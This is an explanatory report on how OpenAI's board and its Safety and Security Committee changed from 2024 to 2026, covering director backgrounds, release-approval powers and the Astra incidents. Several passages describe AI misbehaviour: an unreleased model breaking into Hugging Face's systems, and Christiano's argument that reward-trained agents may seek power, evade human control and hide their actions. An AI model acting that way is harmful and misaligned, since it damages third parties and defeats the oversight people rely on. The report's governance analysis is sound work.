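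OpenAI's board named no successor in its statement about Summers's resignation. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is an AI researcher, and no economist or university social scientist appears to have taken Summers's place. This is consistent with OpenAI having wanted him more for his standing in a crisis than for his economics, although the directors may have had other gaps to fill first.

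## The directors appointed since March 2024

When Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo took over in late November 2023, only they could vote on who would join them. Taylor had promised to add experience in safety and policy. Between March 2024 and September 2026, the board appointed ten directors. Seven of them, including Altman, had made their careers running, advising or financing companies. The other three were a retired general, Paul Nakasone, and two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

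### Three executives in March 2024

On 8 March 2024, the day it released its summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI named three new directors alongside Altman. It said all three had led global organizations and dealt with complicated regulation, and called their appointment "a first step" towards a larger board.

Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who ran product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she helped lead the development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, from 2009 to 2014 and chief executive of the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. Her foundation experience is especially relevant because OpenAI's directors govern a charity and most of them had worked only in business. Nadella had suggested her during the negotiations of November 2023. None of the other people he and his Microsoft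 colleagues are known to have proposed the same day has joined the board. Her appointment may reflect Microsoft's influence, but her record would have put her on many lists of candidates.

Nicole Seligman is a lawyer who advised Bill and Hillary Clinton as a partner at the Washington firm Williams & Connolly. She later became general counsel of Sony, where she oversaw legal and compliance matters worldwide. When she joined OpenAI's board, she was also a director of three listed companies. WilmerHale had just criticized the old board's procedure, and a former general counsel could be expected to insist on a proper one.

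Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, which she had taken public six months earlier. Before that she ran the main Facebook app, including its news feed and advertising.

Taylor said the new directors would enable the board to "oversee OpenAI's growth" and keep the company to its mission. OpenAI did not claim that any of them knew about AI safety. Taylor did not fulfill the safety part of his promise until Kolter joined in August.

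Four of the seven directors now had ties to Facebook. Taylor and D'Angelo had been its chief technology officers, Simo had run its app, and Desmond-Hellmann had sat on its board. The old board had found Karnofsky and Toner in the circle around Open Philanthropy, and the new one seems to have recruited from a different circle in much the same way. The Facebook ties suggest that the initial board preferred people whose work it could judge firsthand, though they don't mean that the directors agree with one another.

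Simo left the board between 7 May and 28 October 2025. On 7 May, OpenAI (2025) published a message in which Altman named her chief executive of Applications, a new post in charge of the company's business and product teams. He wrote that she had served as a director "over the past year". Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* lists the nine directors at the time of the October restructuring, and she is not among them. Shopify's *Board of Directors* confirms that she is a former OpenAI director but gives no date. She started the new job in August 2025, so she had probably left the board by then.

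Her move meant that she now reported to Altman, whom she had supervised as a director. He wrote that a leak had forced him to announce it a few weeks early, so they must have been discussing the job while she was still an outside director. It isn't public whether she abstained from decisions about him during that time. In July 2026 she moved to a part-time advisory role, and has not returned to the board.

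### Paul Nakasone and the case for a security specialist

Paul Nakasone joined on 13 June 2024, four months after retiring as head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and Cyber Command runs the US military's operations in computer networks. Nakasone helped create Cyber Command and led it for longer than anyone else.

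OpenAI (2024) gave security as the reason for appointing Nakasone. It wanted to protect the supercomputers on which it trains its models, the data that customers entrust to it, and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it and without OpenAI's restrictions on its use. OpenAI also expected Nakasone to help it understand how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. His first assignment was the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had formed the month before.

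He ran organizations that both break into networks and defend them, so he knows how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal model weights. He can ask OpenAI's managers which employees can copy the weights, how quickly the company would notice a theft, and whether it has tested its defences against a capable attacker. He is also better placed than most directors to judge how much a model that is good at hacking would add to what governments and criminals can already do.

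Nothing in Nakasone's record suggests that he could tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested, or whether OpenAI's safety tests measure what its researchers think they measure. Security in his sense mostly means protecting a system from people, while AI safety also covers what the system itself might do when nobody has attacked it. OpenAI presented his appointment as evidence of its commitment to "safety and security", and he clearly brought expertise in security. The board still had no AI researcher for the first two months of his term.

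Critics were more worried about Nakasone's ties to the NSA. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, wrote on X that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on the board, and told people never to trust OpenAI or ChatGPT. ChatGPT users enter medical worries, business plans and private letters, and an intelligence agency could learn a great deal from them. The concern also had a basis in Nakasone's time as NSA director. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which Nakasone acknowledged that the agency bought commercially available records of internet traffic inside the United States. The records covered connections, not the contents of messages.

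Snowden's claim about the motive goes further than the evidence. Directors do not normally handle customers' conversations, and the government can demand data through the courts regardless of who sits on the board. No public evidence indicates that Nakasone has given his former agency access to anything. OpenAI's stated case for appointing him also includes a privacy benefit, since stolen chat logs harm users.

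A milder version of the objection is more convincing. OpenAI's board may have to decide how hard to resist a government request for data, or how closely to work with the military. Nakasone spent his career on the government's side of such questions, so he will probably be more sympathetic to the government. OpenAI could have balanced his appointment with someone who had worked mainly on privacy or civil liberties, but it has not, and neither Taylor nor Nakasone mentioned surveillance in the announcement.

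Since leaving government, Nakasone has founded an institute for national defence and global security at Vanderbilt University. According to Inside Philanthropy, he wants it to produce "policymakers who can code, and coders who understand policy".

### Adebayo Ogunlesi and the cost of infrastructure

Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined on 14 January 2025, is a financier by profession, unlike any of the directors in 2024. He is the founding partner and chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, a large infrastructure investor, and a senior managing director and board member of the asset manager BlackRock. He had spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, where he headed global investment banking from 2002 to 2004, and had been lead director of Goldman Sachs. Before banking he was a lawyer, and like Seligman he had clerked for Thurgood Marshall at the Supreme Court.

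OpenAI (2025) said Ogunlesi would bring expertise in corporate finance and infrastructure investment. In his May 2025 message, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "become an infrastructure company", building computing systems on an unprecedented scale. This work requires financing for buildings, chips and power stations, and Ogunlesi had spent decades arranging such deals.

The Verge Today's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board* pointed to another need, as OpenAI was then considering how to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The nonprofit's directors must decide how much of the new company the charity should receive, and if they set that share too low, the charity loses money meant for its mission. The deal they approved in October 2025 gave it 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more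 than tenfold over 15 years. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the directors consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. An investment banker on the board could at least question those advisers on equal terms.

Ogunlesi may have a conflict of interest, because he runs a firm that invests in infrastructure and OpenAI's spending creates business for infrastructure investors. OpenAI counts him as an independent director, and neither document describes how OpenAI would handle a deal that involved his firm.

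OpenAI made its most explicit claim about the whole board when it announced his appointment. It said Ogunlesi complemented the board's depth in "technical, AI safety, cybersecurity, regulatory, economic, nonprofit and governance" matters. OpenAI did not match names to subjects, but most are easy to guess. Nakasone covered cybersecurity, Summers economics, and Desmond-Hellmann nonprofits. Seligman probably covered regulation and governance. Several directors had technical backgrounds, but only Kolter could have accounted for AI safety. The board appears to have worked through a list of skills, as large companies commonly do. Such a list does not show whether only one director knows a subject or several know it well enough to argue about it.

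### Two bank chiefs and the planned listing

The board appointed no one for the next eighteen months, during which Simo and Summers left. On 21 July 2026 it added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America with more than 135 million customers. Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, a financial services company more than 240 years old. Both joined the boards of the nonprofit and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company underneath it.

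The OpenAI Foundation explained the choice by saying that both men had led global institutions through technological change and combined innovation with "disciplined governance". It also cited their philanthropy and nonprofit work in healthcare, education and the arts. Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned selling shares to the public.

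Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 8 June that it had filed confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. This is an early step towards an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares on a stock exchange. Two bankers joined the board six weeks later. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called their appointment the clearest signal so far from OpenAI's governance that a listing was coming.

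Their careers fit this reading. Quartz (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading the filing. Vince had spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer and treasurer, and Vélez had worked at both banks. Vélez had also been a partner at Sequoia Capital before he founded Nubank in 2013. Sequoia was among the OpenAI investors that wanted Altman back in 2023, but Vélez had left the firm a decade earlier.

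Vince's role on the audit committee is the strongest evidence of a link to the listing. This committee checks a company's accounts and deals with its outside auditor, and US exchanges require listed companies to have one made up of independent directors. NeoFeed, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Vince would chair the committee, while Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026) said only that he was joining it. The two reports are compatible, because a committee's chair is also a member. Vince probably is the chair, since NeoFeed's version is more specific and comes from a stronger source, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention the committee.

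The expected listing date kept moving. In July, Quartz still described a possible listing that autumn, while Dina cited a Bloomberg report that it could come as soon as 2027. On 20 August, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff to expect the listing in 2027, or earlier if growth held up. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue, and OpenAI's losses were widening. In early November, Brockman told a California conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

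On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave a narrower date for the IPO and reported trouble with a private share sale. In September, OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That was still almost 50% higher than the $852 billion valuation Quartz had reported in July.

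If OpenAI keeps to this schedule, Vélez and Vince will have been directors for five to eleven months when the company lists. That gives an audit chair a sensible amount of time to learn the accounts before investors and regulators start to rely on them. The case that they were appointed because of the listing is therefore good, but circumstantial. OpenAI also sells to banks and other large businesses, and the Foundation needs directors who can manage a stake worth more than $100 billion, so two bankers would have been useful even without a listing.

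The earlier appointments are weaker evidence that OpenAI was choosing directors to prepare for a listing. Simo had just taken a company public when she joined, but OpenAI didn't file until more than two years later. Ogunlesi's appointment fits OpenAI's restructuring and its need for infrastructure money much better than a listing still about two years away.

### Counting the board

The table below puts each director in one category, based on what they did for most of their career before joining the board. OpenAI employees count as company executives unless their main job was research. The rows for March 2024 and for the period after Summers left come from OpenAI's own lists of directors. The other rows are based on the arrivals and departures described so far, and the last row is correct only if nobody has left since Christiano joined.

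| Date | Directors | Company executives | Outside executives and financiers | AI researchers and AI policy scholars | Other academics | Former officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023, before the vote | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 November 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| August 2024 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| January 2025 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
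| Late November 2025, after Summers left | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Since September 2026 | 11 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Altman and Brockman are company executives. Sutskever, Toner, Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers or policy scholars. Summers is the only other academic, and Nakasone is the only former official. Everyone else is an outside executive or financier.

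Some of these classifications are debatable. Counting McCauley as an AI policy scholar, because of her post at RAND, would raise researchers' share of the seats in November 2023 from a third to a half. Summers counts as an academic here because he spent more of his career at Harvard than in government.

Desmond-Hellmann is the hardest director to classify. She was a professor and a university chancellor, and her work at Genentech was scientific. But most of her senior jobs involved running large organizations, and OpenAI emphasized her experience leading them. Moving her to the academics would lower the count of outside executives by one in every row from March 2024 onwards, but outside executives would still be the largest group in each.

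When Christiano joined the board, he was a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation listed this job first among his qualifications, but his main work has been research. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded his own research organization.

Researchers' share of the board fell from a third to zero within days and stayed there for more than eight months. It has since risen to two of eleven seats, or 18 percent. McCauley and Christiano are hard to classify. Counting McCauley as a researcher would make the fall larger, and counting Christiano as an official would make the recovery smaller, but the share would still have fallen and then partly recovered.

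Executives from inside and outside the company made up four of the six directors before the dismissal and make up eight of eleven now, a rise from 67 to 73 percent. The common summary that executives replaced researchers is therefore only partly right. The share of directors who work for OpenAI changed more. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company and held half of the seats in November 2023, while Altman is now the only employee on the board.

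Since Sutskever was an employee, Toner was the only outside researcher on the old board. The board now has two, Kolter and Christiano, and their share of the seats is slightly larger than hers was. But when Sutskever left, the board lost a scientist with daily knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI, which Kolter and Christiano cannot easily replace from outside.

Among the executives and financiers, the share of financiers has grown. In March 2024 the outside executives came from technology, medicine, law and media, and none had made a career in finance. Since July 2026 three of the seven have been financiers. Vélez could count as a technology founder as well as a banker, but the board has two financiers even without him.

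The table also doesn't show how much power each director has. It lists D'Angelo as an outside executive, but he sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to fix or delay a model before release. Board size also affects each director's power. In November 2023 a majority took four votes, and Sutskever and Toner supplied two of them. On a board of eleven a majority takes six, so two researchers who agree need to persuade four colleagues.

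The table covers only the nonprofit's board. Kolter and Christiano vote on that board but are non-voting observers on the board of the company, OpenAI Group. If everyone else still serves on both boards, the company's board has nine voting directors, none of whom is an AI researcher.

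## The Safety and Security Committee and the return of AI researchers

Kolter and Christiano get their strongest formal power from the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model. The committee began in May 2024 as a much weaker advisory group that included Altman.

### An advisory committee with Altman on it

Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, six months after losing his board seat, and Jan Leike left the same week. They had co-led the superalignment team, which worked to prevent long-term disasters from advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Altman and Brockman replied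 that they did not yet know when new models would reach their safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

The board formed the committee on 28 May. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and Taylor, who was the chair. Five employees joined them, including Mądry, the head of preparedness, and Pachocki, by then the chief scientist. Mądry and Pachocki had resigned in November 2023 when the old board dismissed Altman. Altman and the employees made up six of the nine members, so most of the people reviewing OpenAI's safety work were also responsible for it. Fortune (2024) expected Altman's place on the committee to attract scrutiny.

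The committee could only make recommendations. It had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's processes and safeguards and report to the full board, and OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. The full board already had more power, but it had no director who could judge a technical safety report. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, Altman and his team decided on releases but the board could reverse their decisions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore.

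### Kolter becomes chair

Kolter joined the board and the committee on 8 August 2024. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had worked at the university for 12 years. Much of his research is on robustness, a system's ability to keep working when someone tampers with its input. OpenAI (2024) credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team showed that a computer could search automatically for ways around a language model's safeguards.

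This work is closely related to what the committee has to judge. When managers report that a model refuses dangerous requests, Kolter knows how an attacker would try to make it comply and can ask whether the testers tried hard enough.

When he joined, he was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up specializing in AI safety and security. If Gray Swan sold its services to OpenAI, the director overseeing safety would have an interest in how OpenAI spent its safety budget. OpenAI disclosed the advisory role in its announcement but did not explain how it would handle such a conflict.

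After the 90-day review, OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an "independent Board oversight committee", which it announced on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on the committee. Engadget reported the change under the headline *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

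OpenAI never explained why Altman left the committee. A spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked in April 2025 for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The obvious reason is that few people would have believed the committee was independent while the chief executive sat on it.

The board set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024, which the California Attorney General later quoted in his memorandum with OpenAI. Altman was a director, so he presumably agreed to the new arrangement.

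### From a finished model to a release

Management decides first on a release, and the committee can then stop it. The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, which the company began rewriting in August 2026. The framework covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

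Staff first run automated tests to measure how much a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that improves AI itself. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. If the results leave doubt, the group can ask for deeper research, such as attacks on the model by human experts or tests by outside organizations.

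The group then decides whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. An example in cybersecurity is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

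For these models, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It sets out how the harm could happen, what protects against it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger protections. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership "for final decisions", as OpenAI put it when it introduced the second version.

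Those decisions are final only within management. Under the September 2024 arrangements, the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for every major release. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and monitoring after release, and is in regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams.

OpenAI's descriptions of the committee's powers have become stronger. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including by delaying a release until safety concerns were addressed. This could mean that the committee needed the board's support. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the power to delay a release, without mentioning the full board.

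The October 2025 memorandum describes the committee's authority most clearly. It lets the committee demand "mitigation measures", which can go as far as stopping a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI and California agreed that the committee already had this authority, so they presented the text as confirming existing practice.

The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds matters because OpenAI can relax its own rules. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Even if management concluded that these terms permitted a release, the committee could still refuse it.

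The committee can also act on harms that the framework does not cover. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," Kolter told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2025) published. One example in the article is a badly designed chatbot that damages people's mental health.

No executive can formally overrule the committee. The memorandum required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI Group released a model the committee had blocked, it would break that contract.

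The Foundation's full board is in a stronger position because it created the committee and could presumably replace its members or narrow its powers. Six of the eleven directors could probably get around a halt this way. But OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so the directors could not remove its power to order a halt without the Attorney General knowing.

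The committee's main weakness is that it learns about a model largely from the managers who want to release it. Kolter is much better than most directors at finding flaws in a technical report, but he cannot question test results he has not seen.

Outsiders also know little about the people who prepare the evidence. Obsolete noted that OpenAI's framework does not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

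The Foundation can get technical help from OpenAI Group, which must provide staff, research and access to models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this right to have a test repeated, although the people repeating it might be employees of the company under review. The Foundation was still building its own staff in March 2026, when Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that it was looking for an executive director.

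### What the attorneys general obtained

The recapitalization of October 2025 made the committee's powers part of OpenAI's commitments to Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review a year earlier, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge and put a public benefit corporation under it.

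Jennings announced on 28 October that she would not object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she had secured. Bonta's office had signed its own memorandum with OpenAI, dated 27 October. He told Fortune (2025) that he would not go to court to oppose the plan.

The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, but it controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove them, though the memorandum does not describe this power as "sole", so someone else may share it. OpenAI Group cannot create other shares that carry a vote on the election of directors without the Foundation's agreement. Investors can therefore own most of the company without being able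 to elect any of its directors, and a stock market listing would not in itself change this.

OpenAI Group's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. Many decisions, such as when to release a model, involve both commercial and safety questions, so a director could try to avoid the rule by calling a decision commercial. The memorandum makes this harder by treating all the committee's decisions as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the earlier restructuring plan, called the rule "a critical foundational requirement".

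Both attorneys general required the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and stay off OpenAI Group's. This is probably meant to keep the chair free of any duty to shareholders. As chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, along with any other safety and security information they get. But because he is not a director of the company, he cannot vote on its budget, executives or strategy, all of which affect how much safety work gets done.

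Most of the other directors serve on both boards, so they have to supervise themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is an obvious counterexample, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's broader doubt that the nonprofit's control works in practice.

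OpenAI promised California that directors who sit on both boards would receive annual training in the duties they owe to each. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training. The state's ability to keep asking questions is a stronger safeguard. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The memorandum does not require similar meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

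### The second Foundation-only director

Kolter was initially the only OpenAI Foundation director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware required at least two such directors, including the committee's chair, within a year of the recapitalization, by 28 October 2026. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. He joined its board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

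Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation's account is more reliable because the Foundation was describing its own appointment and specified that he would have no vote at the company. If Axios were right, he would not count towards Delaware's requirement.

OpenAI therefore met Delaware's condition on time. California's narrower wording requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the others should have given up a seat at OpenAI Group, though no such move appears to have been announced. The word could also mean anyone who is a director at the deadline, and then his appointment satisfies both states. The second reading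 seems more natural because OpenAI had a year to meet the condition, but the wording allows either.

With Christiano on the board, the votes are probably as follows. The last two rows assume that all the other Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board and that the committee's membership has otherwise not changed since September 2024.

| Body | Voting members | Researcher directors with a vote | Researcher directors observing |
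|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board before the vote of November 2023 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI Group's board | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety and Security Committee | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Researcher directors have their greatest influence on the committee. To form a majority, they need to persuade only one of its other three members, D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman. D'Angelo voted with two researchers in November 2023.

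### Christiano's record and his reasons for joining

While leading alignment research at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He later joined the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and worked on testing advanced models for capabilities that affect national security.

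Christiano comes from the same circle around Open Philanthropy as Karnofsky and Toner. The Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry’s safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. He put it at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, which implies that the risk rises to roughly 6 percent a year after the first year. He warned that these figures express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

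Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of this research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, improving them provides more and better researchers, which speeds up the next improvement. He thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

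The other part of the argument is that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent that learns to pursue reward above all else may seek power, evade human control and hide what it has done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this was more than theoretical. Very fast progress would make the problem harder to solve and failure more harmful. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and most of them could die.

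Someone can accept Christiano's concern about training and still doubt the speed of the feedback loop. He called the evidence for the loop very uncertain, and a slower one would leave more time to find and fix misaligned behaviour. His estimates reflect that uncertainty, leaving an 85 percent chance that no such catastrophe happens within three years. Even so, few boards have a director who publicly estimates a 4 percent chance of such a disaster in their industry within a year.

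Christiano wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI’s safety practices in particular". But he criticized the whole industry, including OpenAI, for not being on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well to the challenge, and he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors took these issues. He still asked the public to judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

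Christiano kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from all evaluations avoids the conflict of interest he would have in evaluating competitors' models, but it also means the government loses one of its experts for work he used to do. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he would also recuse himself when OpenAI's board discusses its dealings with his government employer.

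### The committee's record in 2026

The committee's biggest test came in the summer of 2026, before Christiano joined. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

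OpenAI then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said teams could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted her and Pachocki on the changes. The company's new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

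These pauses were costly, and the reports attribute them to OpenAI or its executives. None of them credits the committee.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, within days. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under the published process, the advisory group would recommend whether to accept the new safeguards as adequate, management would decide, and the committee would oversee the process.

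TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Сизов (2026) relayed the report in Ukrainian in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The report does not establish how the committee used this authority. The committee may have examined the safeguards closely and approved them, or accepted management's judgment after a briefing. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

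Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Reuters attributed the decision to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether management acted on its own or the committee insisted.

| Decision | Date | Who made it, according to the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the safety assessment for the o1 model | September 2024 | The committee and the full board |
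| Pause of Astra work below the new security standard | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Pause of deployment-focused training and hold on the largest run | August 2026 | OpenAI, with explanations from two executives |
| Classification of Astra as Critical | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI, with the committee able to stop it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI |

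The committee may have had a part in decisions that OpenAI announced as its own. Managers who know that the committee can block a release have a reason to hold back a model themselves. The committee could also have asked for the pauses privately and let executives announce them. The best evidence of its independence would be a case in which it blocked a model that management wanted to release, but no such case appears to be public.

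The pauses also raise the question of whether the committee can halt work on unreleased models. It oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but the memorandum specifically mentions halting only a release. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and most of the August pauses concerned training. The committee could argue that stopping a dangerous training run is a "mitigation measure", while management could answer that halting a release is the strongest measure the text allows. The memorandum does not resolve this, though the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group may.

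The committee may also have a say in the new Preparedness Framework. In September 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches, which the committee would approve. If the rewritten policy is part of that framework, Kolter and Christiano can help set the rules for judging the company's next models, as well as review its decisions afterwards.

In October 2026 three dismissed safety researchers asked the committee for help. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), also addressed the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its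 promise to embed independent evaluators in the company and to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

OpenAI's "research leaders", not the committee, replied that an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Balesni maintained that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

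Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers dispute the company's account. The committee could ask to see the evidence, and it has good reason to. The safety teams are its main source of information besides management, but they are useful in that role only if employees feel free to tell directors what their managers leave out.

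## Competing explanations of the change in expertise

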